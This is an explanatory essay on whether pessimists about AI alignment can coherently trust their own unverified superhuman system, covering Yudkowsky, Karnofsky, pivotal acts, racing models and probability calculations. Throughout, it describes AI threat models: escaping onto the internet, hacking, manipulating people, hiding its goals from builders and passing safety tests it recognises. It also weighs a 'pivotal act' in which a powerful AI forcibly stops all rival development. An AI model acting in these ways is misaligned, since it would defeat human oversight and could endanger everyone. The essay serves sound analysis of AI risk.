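# Pessimism about AI alignment and confidence in one's own unverified superhuman system

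## The pessimistic forecast and the plan to build first

AI alignment is research on making artificial intelligence (AI) systems do what their builders intend. Some researchers expect this effort to fail. They think that if developers continue on their current course, someone will build an AI far more capable than any human, it will pursue something its builders did not intend, and humanity will not survive. Some of these pessimists have also proposed, or have seemed to readers to propose, that one careful project build such an AI first and use it to stop everyone else from building one. The plan works only if the project's own AI is aligned. Critics answer that the pessimists' reasons for expecting everyone else's system to go wrong apply to this one too. The dispute is over whether someone can reasonably believe the forecast and also have much confidence in the plan.

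### Alignment and default risk

An AI system is aligned if it does what its builders intend without catastrophic side effects, and misaligned if it pursues something else. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) similarly calls a system aligned if and only if it acts as its users or designers intend. Neither definition requires those intentions to be good. An aligned system controlled by a tyrant would serve the tyrant, and *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) treats that as a catastrophic risk separate from the risk that everyone loses control of the system.

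Superhuman AI is AI that outperforms people across most or all intellectual work. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, distinguish two levels. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) would do most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans. Artificial superintelligence would go well past that, perhaps as far ahead of people as people are of frogs or fieldmice. It might arrive soon after AGI, because AI systems that can do AI research could help build systems that do it better still. Researchers call this feedback loop an intelligence explosion. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a proposal for a worldwide halt, allows for a loop lasting months or a few years. Sceptics doubt that the wider economy could speed up so much, since even brilliant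 ideas must go through procurement and production, as Rendall and colleagues acknowledge. The speed matters for alignment because a fast loop leaves little time between systems whose alignment failures people could recover from and systems whose failures would be irreversible.

Default risk is the probability of catastrophe from misaligned AI if development continues as it is now, with no special plan. The case for a very high figure starts from how developers make modern AI. They train a system instead of writing its goals into it. An automatic procedure adjusts billions of numbers inside the system until its outputs score well on the training tasks. The score depends on behaviour, and many different internal goals could produce the same good behaviour in training but different behaviour in new conditions. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI),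 a Berkeley nonprofit, compares training to human evolution. Natural selection rewarded only leaving descendants, yet it produced people who use contraception. According to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, nobody can say with certainty why a present-day AI made a given choice, or how it would act in situations unlike its training.

Such a flaw does little harm in a weak system. *Misalignment or misuse?* argues that a sufficiently intelligent system would plausibly be more powerful than humanity and able to dominate it. The AI might then kill people to prevent them from building a competitor, or as a side effect of pursuing goals that don't include human survival. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) attributes to this school of thought the view that activating a superintelligence before solving alignment is irreversible,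 because people could never regain control over it or change its goals.

This is a chain of claims, so the default risk can be nearly certain only if every claim is nearly certain. Suppose someone assigns a 90% probability to superhuman AI arriving, 90% to it being misaligned if it arrives, and 90% to catastrophe if it is misaligned. The product is only 73%. For the product of three equal probabilities to reach 95%, each must be a little over 98%.

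Some people do give estimates that high. *A.I.'s Prophet of Doom Wants to Shut It All Down* (2025), a New York Times profile of Yudkowsky, opens with him telling the reporter that AI was 99.5% likely to kill him. Yudkowsky also wrote a book with Nate Soares, MIRI's president, and its central claim, according to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), is that building superhuman AI leads to loss of control by default. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025), a review of the book, describes a post of April 1, 2022, ostensibly a joke, in which Yudkowsky announced "death with dignity" as MIRI's new strategy because humanity was not going to solve alignment "or even try very hard".

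Most AI researchers are far less pessimistic. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its surveys of the field reports that in 2023 the median respondent gave about a 5% chance to an outcome like human extinction, or 10% under one wording of the question. The pessimist in this dispute gives about a 5% chance to *avoiding* the disaster. Neither the survey's 5% nor Yudkowsky's 99.5% is strictly a default risk, which is the risk if governments and companies don't change course. A forecast of what will actually happen already includes some chance that they do, so a person's default risk may be higher than the overall figure they quote.

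### The first critical try

Engineers usually learn to make a dangerous thing safe by building it, watching it fail and correcting it. In "AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities" (June 2022), a numbered list of 43 reasons to expect disaster, Yudkowsky argues that this method fails where it is most needed. In item 3, he writes that alignment must be right on the "first critical try", the first operation of a system able to kill everyone if misaligned, because if that try fails, nobody will be left to correct the error.

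His examples of such systems involve nanotechnology, meaning machines built at the scale of molecules, which he thinks a superhuman AI could design. A system qualifies if its builders have authorised it to make such machines. It also qualifies if it could get onto the internet without permission and pay somebody to mix the ingredients, hack enough computers to run something smarter than itself, or manipulate the people it talks to as if they were machinery. Builders can gather all sorts of information from weaker systems first, but they cannot learn from the one failure that matters. Yudkowsky is pessimistic about getting alignment right on the first attempt and in the time available. He does not call it impossible, and he thinks that with unlimited retries people would find out within a hundred years which ideas work.

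The phrase "first critical try" suggests more than it establishes, as Carlsmith (2024) explains in *On first critical tries in AI alignment*. He ties the idea to the first AI with a "decisive strategic advantage", roughly the ability to kill or disempower all humans if it tried. From then on, human survival depends on what the AI chooses to do rather than on what it is able to do. But drinking from a new bottle of water is also a critical try, since the water could be poisoned, and nobody worries about it because poison is so unlikely. People also sometimes get hard technical things right the first time, as they did with the moon landing, because they have learned enough beforehand in less risky settings that were similar enough.

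So item 3 implies that a mistake would be unrecoverable, but not that one is likely. To conclude that ruin is nearly certain, the pessimist must also claim that builders cannot learn enough about the dangerous system from weaker ones. Carlsmith takes this claim to be the core of the worry. One reason to believe it is that a misaligned AI might work against the builders' attempts to find out what it wants.

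Carlsmith is also unsure that a single AI will ever hold such an advantage. If power, including power exercised through AI, stays distributed widely enough, no single system could take over, and he thinks people should work towards that. The plan to build first would instead concentrate power, because it calls for one system strong enough to prevail over every other builder.

### The pivotal act

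In item 4 of "AGI Ruin", Yudkowsky responds to the suggestion that people avoid the dangerous first critical try by deciding not to build AGI. He argues that this won't work because the necessary chips are everywhere and researchers keep improving the algorithms and publishing them. Two years after the leading actor becomes able to destroy the world, he writes, five others will be able to as well, and weaker actors will follow. If every powerful actor holds back, that only delays the danger, unless progress in both computer hardware and software stops completely worldwide. Yudkowsky thinks humanity has both a deadline and only one try, and that either constraint alone would put it in grave danger.

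The careful project also has to build something that changes what the others can do. A sponge, to use his example, is perfectly safe, but building one does nothing to prevent a less careful company from destroying the world six months later.

This draws a pessimist to the pivotal act, one large action that prevents anyone else from building an AI that destroys the world. Its proponents usually imagine performing it with a powerful AI. According to item 6, somebody must perform it while only one or a few actors have AGI. Yudkowsky's usual example is "burn all GPUs". GPUs (graphics processing units) are the chips developers use to train and run most large AI systems, so rivals could not continue without them.

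Yudkowsky does not propose actually using tiny machines to find and shut down every GPU. They would have to operate in a very complicated open environment, which would make the task needlessly hard to align. He uses the example to indicate how much power a pivotal act requires, and describes it as a mild overestimate. He chose an act he could disown because he thinks every known pivotal act is outside what people will accept in public discussion. The example also serves as a test of whether an alignment proposal would still work on a system that could shut down all the world's GPUs. Yudkowsky says many proposals fail because the system they describe either could not do anything that large or would no longer be easy to align if it could. In 2017, MIRI called a system with only the capabilities needed to end the danger a "minimal aligned AGI", though Yudkowsky denies that any act weak enough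 to be safe would end it.

The original definition of "pivotal act" is broader. *"Pivotal Acts" means something specific*, a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes Arbital, an online reference work on alignment, which defines it as an action that will make a large positive difference a billion years later. According to the post, people were discussing the term by 2020, and it spread after MIRI released a set of conversations in 2021, with most people picking it up from context. The definition is deliberately strict so that people don't apply the term to every project that helps a little. A pivotal act doesn't have to be destructive. In one example from the same circle, an AI builds a device for scanning human brains, and its owners run fifty researchers as simulations at ten thousand times normal speed. Those researchers could do a century's work on alignment in under four days without racing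 anyone, though they might still fail.

Governments have their own reasons for wanting to be first. Rendall and colleagues describe a widespread American belief in a race with China, and some writers think that whoever reaches superintelligence first could take over the world. A pivotal act relies on the same possibility of dominance, but its proponents want dominance only to end the period in which anybody can build a world-destroying AI.

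The plan to build first appeals mainly to people who accept the pessimistic forecast and think governments won't impose a halt in time. Researchers who expect gradual progress, with several projects at roughly the same level and smaller accidents along the way, see less need for one decisive action and more value in spreading good practice among the leading projects. Others share the pessimistic forecast but want governments to impose a halt. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes stopping progress before anyone creates an AGI that could automate AI research, which is close to the worldwide stop that Yudkowsky names as the one exception in item 4.

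### An unverified system, used in haste

Own-system success is the probability that the system a project builds and deploys under its plan is aligned well enough to do the task without catastrophe. That alignment can be far from perfect. In "AGI Ruin", Yudkowsky says he would accept an AGI that performed a pivotal task with a less than 50% chance of killing more than a billion people, and he thinks the field is not on course to achieve even that.

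A system that has been through thousands of tests may still be unverified. Verification requires evidence, obtained before deployment, that would be much less likely if the system were misaligned. Suppose an aligned system would pass a safety test 99 times in 100, and a misaligned one that recognised the test would pass 98 times. Builders would learn almost nothing from a pass. *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies* describes the same difficulty at the level of an institution. It argues that without a mature science of AI, it is prohibitively hard to build a bureaucracy that reliably tells real solutions from fake ones, and that some parts of the design will have to rest on a theory of cognition that works on the first high-stakes attempt.

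A system can be "hastily deployed" even if its builders are careful people who would gladly wait ten years, because their rivals' progress sets the deadline. If the nearest rival is a year or two behind, the builders have that long to build the system, check it and carry out the act, and they must run it when the time is up, however little evidence they have.

Suppose someone gives default AI development a 5% chance of going well, or odds of 19 to 1 against. The same person trusts a project that is preparing to deploy an unverified superhuman system before its rivals catch up. Can they give that system a 50% chance of success, which is even odds, or 80%, which is 4 to 1 in favour?

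## The argument that pessimism counts against one's own system

Critics of the plan answer that a pessimist has no grounds for giving such a system even odds, let alone better. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Systems built in the default way will very probably be misaligned.
2. The reasons for expecting this apply equally to one's own system.
3. One's own project works in haste and lacks verification, so it has nothing to offset those reasons.
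4. Therefore, one's own system will very probably be misaligned.

Premise 2 is the transfer premise, and most of the dispute is about whether it is true. One can test it by checking whether each of the pessimist's reasons depends on who is building the system. Some apply to every builder. All laboratories train AI systems by scoring their outputs, and many different internal goals could produce the same outputs. A careful project also gets only one first critical try, and its AI could try to hide its goals just as a careless company's could. Other reasons do depend on the builder. A pessimist who expects disaster mainly because companies cut corners can expect less of it from a company that doesn't. The transfer premise would also be partly false if the project's system had an easier job than the systems its rivals would build.

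The argument includes premise 3 because evidence about a particular case can outweigh a general reason for pessimism. Suppose a surgeon believes that a new operation kills 19 patients in 20 because of where a certain artery usually runs. She can still reasonably expect her next patient to live if a scan shows that this patient's artery runs somewhere else. If she has to operate within the hour and has no scan, she has only the general figure to go on.

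### Contradiction, incoherence and unsupported exceptions

A pessimist can consistently believe that systems built by default will very probably be misaligned and that their own project's system will be aligned, though people who make this argument sometimes call that position contradictory. The two claims are compatible because the project doesn't build its system in the default way, and because "very probably" allows for exceptions. Pessimists would contradict themselves only if they said that nobody can align a superhuman system with present methods and that their own project will do so with those methods. Yudkowsky, at least, does not call alignment impossible.

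A pessimist can consistently give default systems a 5% chance of being aligned and their own system an 80% chance, because these are estimates about different systems and no rule of probability requires them to match. A more careful critic might still call the estimates incoherent, meaning that they break the rules of probability, as a 70% chance of rain and a 50% chance of no rain would. That charge holds only if the pessimist also accepts a claim that links the two estimates. If the pessimist grants the transfer premise in full and agrees that nothing else sets the project apart, both systems must have the same chance of being aligned, and the pessimist must revise at least one estimate.

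The remaining charge is that the pessimist has coherent estimates but makes an exception for their own project without supporting it. Pessimists have the most trouble answering this charge because anybody can make such an exception. Five rival laboratories could each give their own system an 80% chance of success and everyone else's 5%. An outsider who knew the same things about all five would have no reason to believe any of them. The pessimist therefore still has to name a difference between their project and the others and explain why it justifies such a different estimate, although the charge does not show that the project will fail.

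The argument counts against confidence in the plan. It leaves the default forecast unchanged, because premise 1 assumes it. A researcher who puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at 5% can ignore the argument and trust the careful project about as much as any other. A pessimist can accept the conclusion and keep the forecast by expecting their own system to fail like everyone else's.

But a pessimist who avoids this conclusion may have to become less pessimistic. Suppose the project is confident because it has found a technique that keeps superhuman systems aligned. Other developers could use the technique too, so the default risk should fall. To keep both its high confidence and its high estimate of the default risk, the project must assume that other developers would never learn of the technique or would refuse to use it. Rendall and colleagues point out that no state wants its rivals to lose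 control of a superintelligence, which gives whoever solves alignment a reason to share the solution. The United States did something similar in the Cold War, when it shared information with the Soviet Union about locks that hinder the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons.

### Karnofsky's objection to the Singularity Institute

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, put an early version of this argument to the Singularity Institute, which was renamed MIRI in 2013. In May 2012 he published a long critique of the Institute as a recipient of donations. *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 1*, a discussion post on LessWrong, reproduces his first objection.

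The Institute hoped for what it called Friendly AI, a superhuman AI whose goals are good for humanity. In the designs people were discussing then, programmers would write the goals as a utility function, a formula that scores possible outcomes, and the AI would act to get the highest score. Karnofsky asks the reader to suppose that the Institute has built an AI vastly more intelligent than people. The Institute also has a formal argument that the AI's utility function is Friendly. It believes the argument is airtight, and 100 of the world's most intelligent and relevantly experienced people have checked it. He puts the probability above 90% that switching the AI on would lead to an outcome as bad as an unfriendly AI would cause.

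Karnofsky says he has no tight argument for the figure, but he gives reasons. The programmers might fail to express their values correctly in the formula. They might express them perfectly and find that the values themselves lead to catastrophe in a way nobody anticipated. The formula might be fine while the AI's model of the world is flawed, and the flaw might not show until the AI has already changed its surroundings a great deal. By the Institute's own arguments, even a small error in any of these places would probably be fatal. Here Karnofsky uses the transfer premise, applying the Institute's reasons for fearing other people's AI to the Institute's own AI.

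His other reason is that complex plans usually fail when nobody can test and correct them. Switching the AI on would mean placing "the world's largest bet on a highly complex theory" with no experiment beforehand.

Karnofsky names four places where the design could go wrong, including a mistake in the formal argument itself. If they are independent, a chance of failure above 90% means that the builders get each one right, on average, less than about 56% of the time, even with 100 expert checkers. Karnofsky also expects failures that he hasn't thought of, and those would account for some of the 90%. Still, a reader who thinks that expert checking catches most errors could accept all his reasons and settle on a much lower figure.

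Karnofsky's scenario assumes more checking than a project racing to build first would have. Such a project would not have a formal argument that 100 people had checked, and if it trained its system in the modern way, it would not even have a formula for them to read. His worry about a badly written formula therefore doesn't apply directly to today's systems. The corresponding worry is that training produces some goal that nobody wrote down and that experts can't check by reading.

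### Failed proofs of security

Karnofsky illustrates his doubts with a comment by Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for his work in cryptography. Dai feared that someone would offer a proof that an AI design was safe, and that either the proof or its definition of safety would turn out to be wrong. He wrote that cryptographers often make both kinds of mistake, even after decades of practice in proving their systems secure. He expected proofs about AGI to be harder, probably much harder, and thought nobody would have decades to improve them.

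MIRI's *Mathematical Proofs Improve But Don’t Guarantee Security, Safety, and Friendliness* (2013) gives examples of both mistakes. In 1979 Michael Rabin proved that an attacker could decrypt messages in his system only by factoring a very large number, which mathematicians assume is hard but have never proved. Ron Rivest soon pointed out that an attacker could break the system much more easily by tricking the user into decrypting a message of the attacker's choosing. Rabin's proof was correct, but his definition of an attack left this one out. In another case the proof was wrong. A group of cryptographers published a new kind of digital signature in 2007 with a four-page proof that it was secure. Two years later, other researchers showed that it was easy to break. The proof contained an error that nobody had noticed.

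Proofs that an ordinary algorithm works correctly seem to fail less often than proofs of security. Dai suggested that this is because people can run an algorithm and discard it if it gives wrong answers, and because they can more easily state what a correct answer is. He thought both were harder with Friendly AI than with cryptography.

MIRI concedes the comparison. Nobody can be certain that a formal definition of friendliness captures everything people care about, or that the reasoning built on it is free of errors, and the definition seems much harder to write than a definition of security. MIRI offered proof as a way to get more confidence than builders could have without it. In the post, MIRI wrote "If we prove it correct, it might work", and that without a proof it "definitely won't work". This is a slogan, though taken literally it gives an unverified system no chance of success. MIRI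 did not expect anyone to prove a whole AGI correct, and mentions the possibility of a proof covering only the top layer of control. But if someone held this view in 2013 and now has high hopes for a system without any proof, they have changed their mind about something, and critics can fairly ask what that is.

Proof does help with one of Karnofsky's worries, the accumulation of small errors. An AI that improves itself rewrites its own program many times. If each rewrite carries a separate 1% chance of corrupting its goals, the goals have only about a 37% chance of surviving 100 rewrites. In a 2005 comment that MIRI's post quotes, Yudkowsky explains that a proof of ten thousand steps is as reliable as one of ten, provided that the underlying logic is consistent. An AI that proved each rewrite correct would therefore not add a new risk each time, but it would also preserve its original goals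 if they were wrong. *Evaluating the feasibility of SI's plan*, a later critique on LessWrong, adds that builders make compromises and mistakes when they turn a design into a program. The program would then be unproven even if the design was proven, and its builders would need the same safety precautions as everyone else.

### Whether not trying is worse

Luke Muehlhauser, then the Institute's executive director, responded in *Reply to Holden on The Singularity Institute* (2012). He wrote that he was glad Karnofsky agreed with the Institute about how hard Friendly AI is, and he added more difficulties instead of defending a higher chance of success. The AI's values might change for the worse when it revises its basic picture of what the world contains. The most careful researchers alive might not be clever enough. Perhaps nobody is altruistic enough to build a Friendly AI when they could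 build one that made them "king of the universe". The idea might even be incoherent. Human brains show that general intelligence is possible, but nothing yet shows that an agent can stably pursue a fixed set of preferences about the world.

He answered that not trying is worse, because humanity will almost certainly get unfriendly AI if nobody works as hard as possible on the friendly kind, while trying gives it "some chance of winning". On this view, Karnofsky had shown only that friendliness research can reduce the risk without removing it, which Muehlhauser said had been the Institute's position all along.

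This reply changes the question from whether the outcome will be good to whether trying makes a good outcome more likely. Suppose the chance of a good outcome is 1% if nobody tries and 8% if the Institute does. Muehlhauser is then right that trying is better, since it makes a good outcome eight times as likely, and Karnofsky is right that the chance of a bad outcome is more than 90%. Anyone who defends a project this way accepts that its system will very probably be misaligned and recommends building it anyway.

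The reply also depends on what else people could do. Karnofsky preferred "tool AI", which, like Google Maps, would give people information and leave them to act on it. Yudkowsky responded in *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’* (2012) with something very like a transfer premise. He argues that a superhuman planner needs most of the same machinery as a superhuman agent, including a model of the world, some grasp of what its user wants and a way of searching for plans, and that each part can go wrong in the same ways. He thinks having a human approve the plans helps less than it seems to. If the tool recommends a DNA sequence and predicts that it will make a protein that cures cancer, nobody can confirm the prediction by looking at the sequence. If its designers make it search for advice that leads to good results, it might find that false advice works better than true advice. Yudkowsky doesn't claim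 that any of these failures is certain, and he allows that a tool might be the best option. But he argues that a safer-sounding description doesn't exempt a design from the general difficulty. A critic of the plan to build first could make the same argument about describing a system as "built by careful people".

Other readers questioned Karnofsky's picture of a bet made without experiments. One commenter under *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 1* wrote that failing to test an intelligent machine would be very silly and asked whether anyone had proposed skipping the tests. Another thought that people designing the first self-improving AI would have help from earlier AIs that could not improve themselves but were much better than humans at formal reasoning and finding proofs, which would lower the risk without removing it. Both commenters were disputing premise 3, and both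 assumed that the builders would have time. A commenter who had doubted for years that anyone could prove an AI friendly instead considered a race, writing that a believer in Friendly AI who rushed to beat another team could be a much bigger risk.

### The version for states

A government that wants to build superintelligence before its rivals need not be pessimistic about alignment, so premise 1 may not persuade it. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that such a government still has a similar problem because of the advantage it hopes to gain. The paper takes two assumptions from advocates of racing and, without defending them, examines what follows for someone who holds both. One is that the first state to build superintelligence gains a decisive military advantage, enough to dominate even states with nuclear weapons. The other is that governments understand this and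 put their own survival first.

A decisive advantage depends on how far behind everyone else is. If AI improved gradually, other states could keep up with their own programmes, or see the danger coming and sabotage or attack the leader's project in time. So the advantage is likely to arise only if capabilities grow extremely fast, perhaps because AI systems have taken over AI research. Fast growth also makes control harder, because methods that worked on one system may fail on a far more capable successor, and the builders have very little time to invent new ones. A race makes this worse by drawing people and money away from research on control. Any failure of control would also be more serious, because a system that can overwhelm every other country's military can also overwhelm its owner's.

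Katzke and Futerman say they take no position on how likely loss of control is. They argue that it is much more likely if superintelligence brings a decisive advantage than if it doesn't. But they end the same passage by concluding that the probability is "high", which doesn't follow. If the risk is 1% with slow growth and four times as large with fast growth, it is still only 4%. A critic still needs the pessimist's premise 1 to conclude that one's own system will very probably be misaligned.

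Combined with that premise, the argument also applies to the pivotal act. A system that can stop every other AI developer in the world needs something close to a decisive advantage. If that advantage comes only from very fast growth, the project will get its system when it is hardest to check. A pessimist could reply that a project might pull ahead slowly. Katzke and Futerman accept that this is possible but think it unlikely, because other states would notice and step in, and advances would spread across borders. The first reason depends on governments paying attention, and Rendall and colleagues expect policymakers to keep dismissing superintelligence as science fiction as long as they lack concrete evidence of it. That would give a project a better chance of pulling ahead slowly than Katzke and Futerman allow.

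### Two defences of racing

Some people treat the risk of misalignment as a reason to race. In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued that a healthy American lead would leave room for safety. In his view, the United States could use part of its lead for extra alignment work at the critical moment, then oversee an international safety regime from a position of strength. He thereby denies premise 3, since the project would no longer be working in haste.

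Rendall and colleagues object that the plan needs a good deal of luck. China would have to refrain from attacking while the United States pulled ahead, and would then have to accept American terms or be defeated with tolerable losses. Washington would also have to want to use its lead for safety work, and they find little sign that the Trump administration cares whether a superintelligence is aligned. On Katzke and Futerman's account of war, a rival has a reason to attack if it sees itself losing badly and a reason to wait if it thinks it can still win. The leader is therefore safest from attack in a close race, when it has no time to spare for alignment. Rivals could also erase the lead by stealing the work. Aschenbrenner's defence works if the leader can be far ahead without its rivals finding out or copying its work, but a lead that depends on enormous data centres would be hard to hide.

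The other defence is that somebody will build superintelligence anyway. In an example from Katzke and Futerman, the United States is 90% confident that it can control the system it is about to build. If it holds back, it sees a 20% chance that China will build one, which would end in either loss of control or Chinese dominance. The United States considers those outcomes equally bad, so it builds, preferring a 10% chance of the worst outcome to a 20% chance. For humanity as a whole, however, building is riskier. If China's system would also have a 10% chance of escaping control, the chance of a catastrophe for everyone is 2% if the United States holds back and 10% if it builds.

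Some advocates of racing admit that a race is terrible but think that governments will never cooperate, so winning is the second-best option. Katzke and Futerman reply that a state should want to race only if it expects its rival to. In their illustration, each state gets 10 points if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets nothing. With those payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will too. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate why treaty monitoring could be good enough even if it is far from perfect.

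Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a preprint from May 2026, work out when this kind of restraint is in a state's own interest. Two states each choose to race or to pause. A state that wins after pausing wins safely, and a state that wins after racing causes a catastrophe with a probability of 15%. The 15% is an assumption that they base loosely on surveys of experts, and it is the same whoever wins. The transfer premise is thus built into the model from the start. A state's expected payoff is

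P(win) × [s − (1 − s)C] + P(lose) × [r(1 − W) − (1 − r)C]

where s and r are the probabilities that its own system and its rival's would be safe, W is how much the loser of a safe race gives up, and C is the cost of a catastrophe compared with the benefit of a safe win. Both states pay C, whichever of them caused it.

The formulas give two thresholds for evenly matched states in a two-state, winner-takes-all race, when there is little uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible and what it takes to build it. If a catastrophe is less than about 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good, each state races whatever the other does. If it is more than about 8.9 times as bad, each pauses whatever the other does. In between, each state pauses if it trusts the other to pause and races if it doesn't. Roussel and colleagues think that governments are coming to see a catastrophe as worse, which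 would make a moratorium easier to sustain. Their model leaves out the option of continuing more carefully instead of pausing. It also ends when one side wins, so it excludes the possibility that the loser builds a system later, which a pivotal act is meant to prevent.

If a pessimist raises the chance of catastrophe in the example from 15% to 95% and changes nothing else, the model implies that a state should pause if its rival pauses, however mild the catastrophe would be. If its rival races, it should race too, unless a catastrophe is about 350 times as bad as a safe win is good. The model treats every precaution as lost speed, so a state that pauses is almost certain to lose to a rival that will probably ruin everyone anyway. Defenders of racing are right that holding back achieves very little if nobody can stop the rival. But a state that races for this reason still believes its own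 system has a 95% chance of ending in catastrophe.

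## When the two estimates can be held together

That state gives its own system the same poor chance of being aligned as its rival's. A pessimist who expects better of one careful project has to assign some probability to systems built in the default way being misaligned while the project's system is aligned. Simple models can show how much probability this requires, but they are illustrations rather than forecasts because every input is an assumption.

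### The rescue rate

Suppose default development has a 5% chance of going well, meaning here that the systems it produces are aligned. The law of total probability gives the chance of an event by splitting the possibilities into separate cases, multiplying the chance of each case by the chance of the event in that case, and adding up the results. Here there are two cases. Either default systems would be aligned (5%) or they wouldn't (95%). Suppose also that whenever default systems would be aligned, the project's own system would be too. The rescue rate, r, is the probability that one's own system is aligned, given that systems built in the default way would not be. Then

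own-system success = 0.05 + 0.95r

If the rescue rate r is 0, the project succeeds only when everyone else would have succeeded too, and its chance of success is 5%. If r is 0.10, that chance is 14.5%. It reaches 50% when r is about 0.47 and 80% when r is about 0.79.

Since r can be anything from 0 to 1, the probability that one's own system succeeds can be anything from 5% to 100%. The whole dispute is about what supports a particular value of r.

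The formula slightly overstates the project's chance of success, because a hurried project might fail where a slower company would have succeeded. This makes little difference to a pessimist. Even if the project failed in every case where default development would have succeeded, its chance of success would fall by only five percentage points, and reaching 80% would require a rescue rate of 0.84 instead of 0.79.

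The required rescue rate depends on how pessimistic the person is to begin with:

| Chance that default development goes well | Rescue rate needed for 50% own-system success | Rescue rate needed for 80% own-system success |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0.60 |
| 20% | 0.38 | 0.75 |
| 5% | 0.47 | 0.79 |
| 1% | 0.49 | 0.80 |

Someone who gives default development an even chance of going well gets much of their confidence in their own project from cases where alignment turns out to be manageable for everybody. A deep pessimist thinks such cases are very unlikely, so their probability that their own system succeeds is close to their rescue rate, the probability that it succeeds if default development would fail.

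This also affects which evidence is relevant. Suppose the project has aligned every system it has built so far, using methods that other companies use too. Someone unsure whether those methods work on superhuman systems would find this record encouraging. But it is weak evidence about r, because r concerns only cases where the usual methods fail.

### A difficulty between two thresholds

The same calculation can start from how hard alignment is. Suppose its difficulty is fixed but unknown. Default projects succeed if the difficulty is at most a, and the careful project succeeds if it is at most b, where b is higher than a. The pessimist gives default development a 5% chance of success, which is the chance that the difficulty is at most a. To give the careful project an 80% chance, the pessimist must put another 75% on the difficulty lying between a and b, where alignment is too hard for default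 projects but not for the careful one. That leaves a 20% chance that it is too hard for both. Giving the careful project even odds requires putting 45% between a and b.

Chris Olah, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, drew a widely used scale for the difficulty of alignment. Its five labels are trivial, steam engine, Apollo programme, P versus NP, and impossible. P versus NP is the open problem in computer science of whether computers can quickly solve every problem whose solutions they can quickly check. *Ten Levels of AI Alignment Difficulty*, which divides the scale more finely, describes alignment research as making a good outcome more likely by dealing with progressively harder scenarios. On that picture, a and b are how far along the scale each kind of project can get before it has to run its system.

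*How hard a problem is alignment*, a LessWrong essay from early 2026, tries to quantify the labels. It estimates that making steam engines reasonably safe took 15,000 to 30,000 person-years over two centuries, and that Apollo, including the earlier rocketry it relied on, took about 3.5 million person-years. These figures are very rough, and the author got most of them by asking chatbots, but they are good enough to illustrate how wide the gap between a and b has to be.

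A pessimist might be sure that alignment needs between 20,000 and 3.5 million person-years of work, and think the true figure is equally likely to fall within each doubling in that range. If default projects have a 5% chance of success, they can manage a problem of up to about 26,000 person-years. A project that could manage twice as much would have about an 18% chance. It would need to manage about ten times as much for even odds, and almost fifty times, roughly 1.25 million person-years, for an 80% chance.

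A pessimist who was more certain about the difficulty would need a smaller advantage. If they put 75% on the narrow band between 26,000 and 52,000 person-years, a project twice as capable as the others would have an 80% chance. But it is hard to see how anyone could know the difficulty that precisely. The essay's guess is that alignment is 10% to 20% done and that people have put in 3,600 to 27,000 person-years. Taking the extremes of both ranges, the whole job could need anything from 18,000 to 270,000 person-years. This range is fifteenfold even though the essay starts from the view that the difficulty probably lies between that of the steam engine and that of Apollo.

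For problems harder than Apollo, person-years are no longer a useful measure of difficulty. The essay estimates that mathematicians have spent only 3,000 to 6,000 person-years on P versus NP, far less than Apollo took, and the problem is still open because it seems to need an idea that nobody has had. More staff or better discipline can't make up for a missing idea. So the probability a pessimist gives to the hardest part of the scale limits their confidence in a project, unless they think it has the missing idea. If they give 40% to "P versus NP or worse", they can give a well-run project without that idea at most a 60% chance of success.

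Evidence from current systems does not narrow the range of possible difficulty much. Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, argues in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025) that alignment could still be as hard as Apollo. He doubts it is as hard as P versus NP, though he thinks it could be close. Alignment would be only as hard as the steam engine if developers just had to train away bad behaviour they can easily detect. Hubinger thinks current models are pretty well aligned, but people can still check most of what these models do by reading it, and he expects the serious difficulty to begin when they can't. His colleague Jan Leike, quoted in Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*, calls the current situation alignment "on easy mode". If they are right, success with today's models is compatible with alignment being anywhere from slightly harder than the steam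 engine to much harder than Apollo.

The threshold model leaves out luck, since it assumes a project always succeeds below its threshold and always fails above it. It also assumes the careful project is the more capable one. A project that hurried enough could have a lower threshold than its rivals, and its chance of success would then be below 5%.

### Ten builders who must all succeed

The planner's position looks much stronger if default risk is high because there are many builders. Suppose ten companies each build a superhuman system, each system independently has an 80% chance of being aligned, and one misaligned system is enough to cause a catastrophe. The chance that all ten are aligned is 0.8^10, or 10.7%. Default risk is therefore about 89%, even though any one system is probably aligned.

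Suppose one of the ten finishes first and uses its system to stop the other nine. The plan needs only that one system to be aligned, so own-system success is 80%. The rescue rate is about 0.78, even though the project is no better than its rivals.

Someone more pessimistic can make the same argument. With ten independent builders, a default risk of 95% means each system has about a 74% chance of being aligned, and even a default risk of 99.5% leaves each with a 59% chance.

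The example shows that the critics' first premise, that systems built in the default way will very probably be misaligned, is ambiguous. It could mean that each system will probably be misaligned, or only that at least one of them will be. The critics' argument needs the first reading. A pessimist who accepts only the second can grant the transfer premise, give their own system the same chance of misalignment as everyone else's, and still expect it to be aligned.

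This defence is only available to pessimists who worry mainly about the number of builders. Someone who thinks current training methods will probably give any superhuman system the wrong goals would give a single builder poor odds even if nobody else were building one.

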